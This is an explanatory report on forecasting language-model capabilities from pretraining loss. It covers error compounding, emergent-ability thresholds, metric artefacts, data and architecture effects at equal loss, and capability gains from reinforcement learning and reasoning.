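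Accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the formula overestimated task success. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% task success within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, that would imply about 95% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To test whether earlier mistakes also contributed, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long text better but were still affected by their own mistakes, while Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not.

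Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading 2025 models could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 could do 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432. If accuracy per step were constant, this fivefold difference would correspond to a loss gap of about 0.0004 nats per step.

These figures don't directly predict performance in practical work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which involve many possible actions and more than one correct plan. Errors also compound less than the formula implies when a model can notice and undo its mistakes.

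Combining steps may be a separate skill from performing each one. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked the open model OLMo-2-7B during training on a task that required copying a word stem and adding two features to it, learning the pattern from examples in the prompt. The model got the first feature right 70% of the time after 76 billion training tokens, and the second after 338 billion. It needed about 3.6 trillion tokens to produce 15% of the combinations that the examples had not shown. Two steps that each succeed 70% of the time would compound to 49%, so compounding alone probably does not explain the delay.

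### Thresholds in size and in loss

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention to tasks on which models score at chance until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which means that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. These are some of the cases they collected:

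| Task | First model above chance | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

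Flat benchmark scores can mislead researchers about whether more compute will help. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

Thresholds fall at different sizes in different model families, so size is a poor way to locate them. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations and Google's LaMDA at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

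In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models with different numbers of parameters and tokens. All the models used the same data, tokenizer and general design. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, six in each language.

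When benchmark scores were plotted against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one with the same loss. On eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA (a test of general knowledge), scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats.

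Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. In their formula, the score above chance is zero until the loss L falls below a threshold η, and below η it is a function f(L) that rises as L falls.

The threshold explains why size can seem to matter so much. Suppose the threshold is 2.2 nats, the exponent for parameters is 0.34, and a model family's loss would level off at 1.7 with unlimited parameters. A model with a loss of 2.3 would score at chance, but would need only 1.7 times as many parameters to reach the threshold. Past that point, further reductions in loss would improve the score.

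However, scores in Du's experiments rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. A large jump appears when a developer compares two models of very different sizes without training any in between. The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du's text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the losses at which OpenAI reported particular abilities.

It isn't clear why four different benchmarks share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks are harder. Their format alone does not explain the shared threshold, because RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, and scores on it rose from the start.

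### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argued, in a passage quoted by *Emergence* (2025), that apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric and not from any fundamental change in the models. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, and a model's accuracy on each token improves steadily:

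| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

When a benchmark requires the whole answer to be correct, scores rise little at first and then steeply. The same models improve in a straight line when scored by the number of wrong tokens. The steep rise again comes from compounding, here because the scoring rule marks the whole answer wrong if a single token is wrong.

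Small tests can add to the effect. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions, so the test would probably miss the model's limited ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that mixing easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold. It recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, question subset or prompt changes, and whether anything inside the model changes at the same point.

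Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule explained the jumps. On six tasks where scores stayed near chance, the loss on the correct answers was improving even in small models. But they also found jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and concluded that scoring was at best a partial explanation.

Du and colleagues tested the argument on MMLU and C-Eval by measuring the probability that the models gave to the correct option, since this probability can rise by any small amount. The probability stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports jumps with a probability-based score on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

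The dispute is partly about the Brier score, a continuous measure on which lower is better. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so the score can improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 without any gain in ability. In Du's experiments, the Brier score improved before the threshold but fell below 0.75 only after it. Du and colleagues suspect that a similar problem affects some of the smooth curves in the 2023 paper.

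The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* likewise rejects the claim that the jumps disappear under other metrics. It notes that the 2023 paper found few jumps across a large collection of benchmarks, but used a strict definition of a jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* still treats the question as contested.

All-or-nothing scoring creates or exaggerates jumps on tasks with long exact answers, and a better metric can reveal progress before the score moves. But this scoring does not explain the bend in MMLU performance, which remains under continuous measures. A smoother metric also doesn't make an all-or-nothing task easier, and Snell and colleagues point out that many practical measures of success are discontinuous. For example, a program with one wrong token may fail to run.

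### The probability of wrong options

Multiple-choice scores can also jump when the probabilities of the wrong options change. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15, so it answers incorrectly. If a larger model keeps the correct option at 0.30 but gives the wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, it answers correctly, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same.

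*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measured how closely models' results on individual questions followed their training compute, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Comparing the correct answer's probability with those of the other options lowered that share to about 40%, and scoring answers only as right or wrong lowered it further. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

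Averaging over many questions does not fully remove the problem, because the effects of small probability shifts need not cancel. A shift from one wrong option to another has no effect on a question where the correct option is far ahead, but it can change the answer where two options are close. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The researchers found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which gives some hope of doing this. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

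### Foreseeing a threshold

Fitting a curve to scores doesn't work while every existing model is at chance, so Snell and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, models on examples of the task. They found that a fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher pretraining loss than one that has seen only a few examples in its prompt. A weak model can therefore show early signs of an ability that would otherwise appear only in a stronger one. When they fine-tuned on more examples, the rise came at an even higher loss.

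They describe the score with a flat line that bends upwards at a threshold loss T:

score = B + A × max(T − L, 0)

B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and L is the pretraining loss. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

T = k × (log D)^a + c

where k, a and c are fitted constants. To make a forecast, they fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data, fit both formulas together, and then reduce D to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain. The resulting T is the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

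Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four benchmarks, and used the 7-billion and 13-billion models to find the true thresholds. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked:

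| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A margin of 0.1 nats is generous. At a loss of 2.2, it corresponds to about a fourfold difference in compute under Chinchilla's formula with the published constants, and more than fivefold with the refitted ones. This comparison is rough because OpenLLaMA uses different text, but it suggests that a prediction could count as a success even if its error were equivalent to the full increase in compute that the method tries to predict across. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats. The GSM8K results were less consistent, with one failed prediction between two successful ones.

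Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters solved less than 0.2% of them. They predicted that the score would begin to rise once loss fell about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. According to Llama 2's scaling law, reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction on.

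Forecasting to four times the compute is a short reach compared with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding results, which spanned a thousandfold gap, but OpenAI's small models could already solve some of the problems. Snell and colleagues warn that their method may not work for models with a different design or training method. It may also work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents, because fine-tuning on one task may not teach all of them.

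When small models succeed occasionally, repeated attempts give better information. Patel and colleagues describe one such method, PassUntil, which measures very low success rates precisely enough to extrapolate them from small models to larger ones. This helps when the jump comes from the scoring rule or from too small a test, but it can't help if the small models do no better than guessing.

Another approach is to predict changes inside the model. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) predicts when a component that lets the model attend to the previous token forms during training. After a single constant was fitted to five Pythia models, the method predicted the timing in six others with a median error of 5%, and all six predictions were within 25%. A version that needed only one measurement from the first 0.4% of training had a median error of about 13%. These results are impressive, but nobody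 has shown that the method can predict a benchmark score.

### Which tasks should jump

Michaud and colleagues' theory gives a general rule. A score should jump if the task depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same point. It should rise gradually if the task draws on skills that models learn at widely different points. Adding the effects of compounding and scoring gives the following guide:

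| | Likely to jump | Likely to rise gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | One rare skill, or several learned together | Many skills learned at different losses |
| Steps | Many, with no chance to correct a mistake | Few, or mistakes are easy to correct |
| Scoring | Only a complete, exact answer counts | Partial credit |
| Small models | Score at chance | Already score above chance |

GSM8K has most of the features in the middle column, since its problems take several steps and only the final answer counts. TriviaQA also requires an exact answer, but its score rose smoothly in Du's experiments, probably because each question depends on a separate fact and models learn facts throughout training. The scoring rule alone is therefore not enough to predict a jump.

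MMLU is a reason not to rely too heavily on the guide. It covers many subjects, so its score should rise gradually, but the score stayed at chance until models reached the threshold. This may be because all its questions share some requirement that weaker models don't meet.

The last row of the table is the easiest to check before a large training run. If small models already score above chance and improve steadily, a developer can reasonably forecast from a fitted curve, such as the S-shaped ones that convert loss to accuracy. If small models score at chance, the developer can fine-tune them on the task to look for an early rise. If even the fine-tuned models stay at chance, the threshold could lie just beyond the next model or far past it.

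## Why equal pretraining loss can hide different ability

Every method of turning loss into a benchmark score relies on a regular relation between the two. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often one exists, using models trained by Gadre and colleagues, who had tested them on 46 tasks but forecast an average over only 17. Looking at each task separately, they found that scores closely followed the expected curve on only 18 of the 46 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a pattern, or had no trend.

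This was a strict test because tasks with an S-shaped curve counted as irregular, even though Bhagia and colleagues used S-curves to forecast several benchmarks well. A more flexible formula would probably fit more than 39% of the tasks.

Changing the text used to measure loss also reversed some conclusions. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, and training on code lowers a model's loss on code without helping it much on CoQA.

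The details of testing matter too. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used more answer options and a different model design. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho had to exclude another benchmark, Social IQa, because a version of the testing software had errors in its answer key.

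Krajewski and colleagues, who forecast 12 benchmarks to within about two points on average, offer the main reply. They report that scores become predictable when the training mixture stays fixed and the models reach a minimum size, which differs by task. Their result is compatible with the 39% figure, which covers a wider range of tasks and generally smaller models. Under those conditions, a forecaster can expect a regular curve on a popular benchmark but can't assume one on a benchmark nobody has checked.

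A score could rise and fall as loss improves even if all models with the same loss get the same score, so an irregular curve also doesn't mean that equal loss hides different ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this agreement between models in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and say that it holds only when the training data is the same. They checked it on two transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. On several easy benchmarks, both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

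### Training data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test what changes the relation between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They compared models that differed in one respect at a time. Changing the training text shifted the whole curve relating the two losses. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually shifted it only slightly (they measured losses in bits per byte when tokenizers differed). Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect.

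The table gives results for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens. Llama is a transformer. Mamba has a very different design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages filtered for educational value.

| Model | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on task answers |
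|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model has a loss of 5.33. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text, partly because one of the five test texts came from the Pile, but they do much worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu models.

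Architecture matters less, but its effect isn't always negligible. With FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's task loss is 0.16 lower than Llama's even though its general loss is slightly higher. Some public models also deviated from the expected curve, even though they were trained on the same data as models that followed it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

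These results concern small models and the loss on correct answers, which doesn't fully determine accuracy. But the effect of training data is large and consistent, and may help explain why GPT-3 and Gopher scored so differently on MMLU despite nearly equal predicted losses.

Loss is an even weaker guide across unrelated models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark scores. A weighted loss on worked solutions, which are closer to the task, did no better, at 0.33. A combination of many token statistics from worked solutions reached 0.81 after the researchers fitted it to scores on other benchmarks. The models also had different post-training, so differences in pretraining can't explain all of the weak correlations.

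### Architecture and training procedure

Older experiments, from a period when researchers usually fine-tuned a model on its tasks before testing it, found larger effects from a model's design. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained transformers of many shapes. One with 12 very wide layers predicted text better than one with 32 narrower layers, but after fine-tuning it scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the narrower model scored 79.9. Tay and colleagues accept that loss can distinguish a tiny model from a huge one, but they warn against relying on it to compare models of similar size, which developers usually have to choose between.

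Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures using the same training text and tokenizer. Several pairs ended with equal loss:

| Model | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MoS-Transformer Large | 800 million | 1.56 | 79.7 |
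| GLU-Transformer Large | 748 million | 1.56 | 74.3 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens its representation of the input from layer to layer, which may discard details the tasks require. The GLU model's low score could come from a bad fine-tuning run, because a GLU model a third of its size scored 74.5.

Differences between the two studies may explain why the Funnel result seems to conflict with the finding that architecture hardly matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared mainstream designs without fine-tuning, while the 2022 study included several unusual designs and trained its models to read a whole input before writing an answer. A developer can rely on loss more safely when choosing between standard designs than when trying one that compresses or discards part of its input.

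Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with the same architecture and almost the same pretraining loss can differ in ability. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text generated by a random grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. A normally trained model reached a loss of 3.204 and identified a hidden grammatical category 49.2% of the time. A model trained with an added objective, designed to harm task performance without raising the loss, reached 3.206 but identified the category only 42.3% of the time. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones at almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped improving.

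They attribute these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters move slightly. Randomness in ordinary training tends to push a model towards flatter solutions, and larger models have flatter solutions available. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the tasks.

These effects were strongest within about 0.01 of the lowest possible loss. Models trained on real text are probably much further from it, since the refitted formula puts Chinchilla's reducible loss at 0.16 nats. On ordinary text, Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with equal loss scored about the same. The artificial-text experiments show that training procedure can matter at equal loss, but they are weak evidence that it matters much in current models.

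### Training for too long

Pretraining loss can also fall while the model becomes a worse starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the training run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

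The checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as training length. To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise raised the loss more in models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model. A smaller learning rate reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

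The increased sensitivity is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that longer training made models flatter. The artificial text and the different ways of measuring sensitivity may explain the disagreement, but neither study tests this.

Springer and colleagues did not find the problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger model might develop the problem later. The risk matters most for small models that developers train far beyond Chinchilla's ratio to reduce the cost of running them.

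### Accuracy and confidence

Even on the same test text, a lower loss doesn't always mean that a model is right more often. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers two-option questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If it is right with frequency a, its loss is

L = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

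A wrong answer costs −ln(1 − c), which grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Take two invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Loss if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Choosing by loss would favour A, although B answers more questions correctly. With its current confidence, B would need an accuracy of 89% to match A's loss. Too little confidence can have the same effect. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.55, which is also worse than A's. The last column shows that the problem is confidence, because rescaling B's probabilities would give it a lower loss than A without changing any of its answers.

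Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. Loss is therefore least reliable for choosing a model that will be used on inputs unlike those in its training.

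They also prove that averaging the loss can hide a mistake almost completely. Suppose a transformer can confidently copy a certain string of zeros and ones at any length. Changing one digit in a very long version barely affects the model's predictions, because each digit is a small part of the input. The model therefore copies the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. The loss on that digit is high, but it is averaged over the whole string. If the string has 1,000 digits and the model gives the changed one a probability of 0.001, the mistake adds only 0.007 nats to the average.

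The proof assumes a common type of transformer that always outputs its most likely token, and it shows that such failures exist but not that they are frequent. Results from Hu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much information average loss leaves out on ordinary benchmarks. S-curves based on average loss picked the better of two training configurations about 64% of the time, while their network, which used early accuracies and individual token probabilities, did so 77% of the time.

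### Noise and a drop of 0.01 nats

Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering loss from 2.00 to 1.99 takes about 1.4 times as much compute, but a loss difference of 0.01 can easily come from the measurement.

Leaked test text can lower a model's loss without improving its ability. If a model has memorised 0.5% of the test tokens and gives each a probability near 1, its measured loss falls by about 0.01 nats. Newer models are more likely to have seen test text because their training sets are usually larger and more recent. A new tokenizer whose tokens are 0.5% longer on average also shifts the loss per token by 0.01 nats. Measuring loss in bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer change but not for leaks.

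Small test sets add random error. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02 nats, twice the drop in question. Testing both models on the same tokens removes much of this error, since a token that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the differences between the models have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, the standard error falls to 0.005 nats. Real tests need more text because tokens from one document are not independent. Benchmark scores also have random error. A score of 50% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is too large to confirm a one-point gain.

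Two runs of the same recipe also end with different losses, because the random seed changes the starting parameters and the order of the training text. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.005 nats. With one run of each recipe, the losses of two equally good recipes would differ by at least 0.01 nats about 16% of the time. With five runs of each, the average losses would differ by that much less than once in 500 comparisons. The spread varies between models, so developers have to measure it, usually on models small enough to train repeatedly.

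Poor tuning can cause much larger errors than the choice of seed. *Small-Scale Experiments* tried random training settings on a model with 4 million parameters, and only 7.9% of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss (about 0.28 nats per token if a token averages four characters). At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did.

Extending fitted curves magnifies the remaining noise. The same researchers fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. In the comparison of normalisation layers, placing the layers before each block gave a lower loss at every size tested. Beyond those sizes, which placement had the lower predicted loss depended on whether the two fits shared an irreducible loss.

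### Checks before trusting a loss comparison

- Train both models on the same data. If the data has to differ, rank the models by task scores, because equal loss may correspond to very different abilities.
- Use the same tokenizer for both models, or convert their losses to bits per byte.
- Tune each recipe separately and train it with several seeds. Treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as a tie.
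- Measure loss on several held-out texts from many documents, including some written after the training data was collected. If the ranking depends on the text, use the text closest to the intended task and give the result less weight.
- Measure at least one task directly, choosing one with many questions on which both models score above chance. Plot the score against loss for several checkpoints of each model. If the models follow different curves, equal loss does not mean equal ability on that task. If the developer plans to fine-tune the model, repeat the test afterwards.

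## Capability gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training or thinking time, so a forecast based on loss needs a correction for both. This correction can be larger than the gain from a new base model.

### How reinforcement learning raises scores

Reinforcement learning suits tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described training on such tasks as the major new stage of building a model in 2025. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method called GRPO then compares the attempts at the same problem:

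advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

The rewards don't prescribe a method, but according to Karpathy, models start to break problems into intermediate calculations. A base model may have all the knowledge a problem requires and still solve it only one time in five, so reinforcement learning can raise its score a lot without adding new facts. The base model's recorded loss stays the same because the developer measured it before this training. Measuring it again would probably not show an improvement either, since the rewards depend on right answers and not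 on predicting human text.

### GPT-4o and o3

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released about a year later, and describes their pretraining losses as roughly the same. The comparison comes from Kaplan's post for Anthropic, which set OpenAI's published losses beside Anthropic's own capability scores. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures from that post:

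| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses can be compared only with each other. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The choice of index hardly affects the comparison, because Epoch AI's public scores are close to the AECI ones, at 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

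GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how little lower loss contributed to o3's lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, had a loss 0.028 nats below GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. Even if the lower loss caused that entire gain, o3's loss advantage of 0.002 nats over GPT-4o would account for less than one point of its lead. The other 21 points came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. At about 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, 21 points would correspond to tasks roughly 18 times as long.

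The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of thinking time. OpenAI wrote that it had increased both by another order of magnitude with o3. The Sonnet models suggest that more modest kinds of post-training also matter. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 2.9 points over its predecessor without extended reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained another 7.6.

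### The yearly gain at a fixed loss

Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how fast capability rises when base-model loss stays fixed. His sample contains every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for his machine. The 19 models have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

He measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for tokenizers, on nine datasets of web text, code and miscellaneous material. All the text dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so none of them could have memorised it. He then fitted a linear formula:

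ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models whose base models are equally good, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), and the formula fitted the scores well (R² = 0.90). Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier, the best score so far at each date, to open-weight reasoning models and found that their frontier rose by 13.3 points a year. Capability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

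The choice of text made little difference to the result. Restricting the sample more drastically, such as to one developer's models, could change the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such as GPT and Claude. He is especially doubtful that it would apply if developers agreed to limit perplexity, because post-training and thinking time would then be their only ways to improve their models, and they might put far more work into them. If the figure did apply, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He leaves aside whether developers could make their models' perplexity look artificially high.

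Besides reinforcement learning, the yearly gain includes any other improvement that came with time and did not lower the loss, such as longer thinking, training on the outputs of stronger models, and tuning to popular benchmarks. Because every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, the estimate excludes the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones. GPT-4o and o3 were 11 months apart, so their 22-point gap amounts to about 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's rate. A gain of 6.9 points a year is a reasonable starting assumption for a developer that already has a reasoning model, but it is probably much too low for one about to build its first.

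### The S-curve for reinforcement learning

A yearly average says nothing about how much a particular amount of reinforcement learning will add. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, addressed this with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that an S-shaped curve described the results more reliably than a power law:

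R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on problems held out from training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. In a repeat of the test with a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000.

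Different training methods had different ceilings. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and the training objective and batch size also affected it. Other popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that performs better with little compute can perform worse with more, so someone who compares two methods in a short trial may choose the wrong one.

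Later work has questioned whether the ceiling is measurable in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve flattens only late in training, far beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Several groups have therefore used a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R = R_ref + b × log(C/C_ref)

where R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Both formulas fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. Their predictions were highly reliable at up to twice the fitted compute for maths and for average scores, but varied more on coding and planning.

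An invented example shows why a good fit is not enough to choose between the formulas. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The straight line below has the same height and slope as the S-curve at that midpoint:

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 47% |
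| 100,000 | 56% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 86% |

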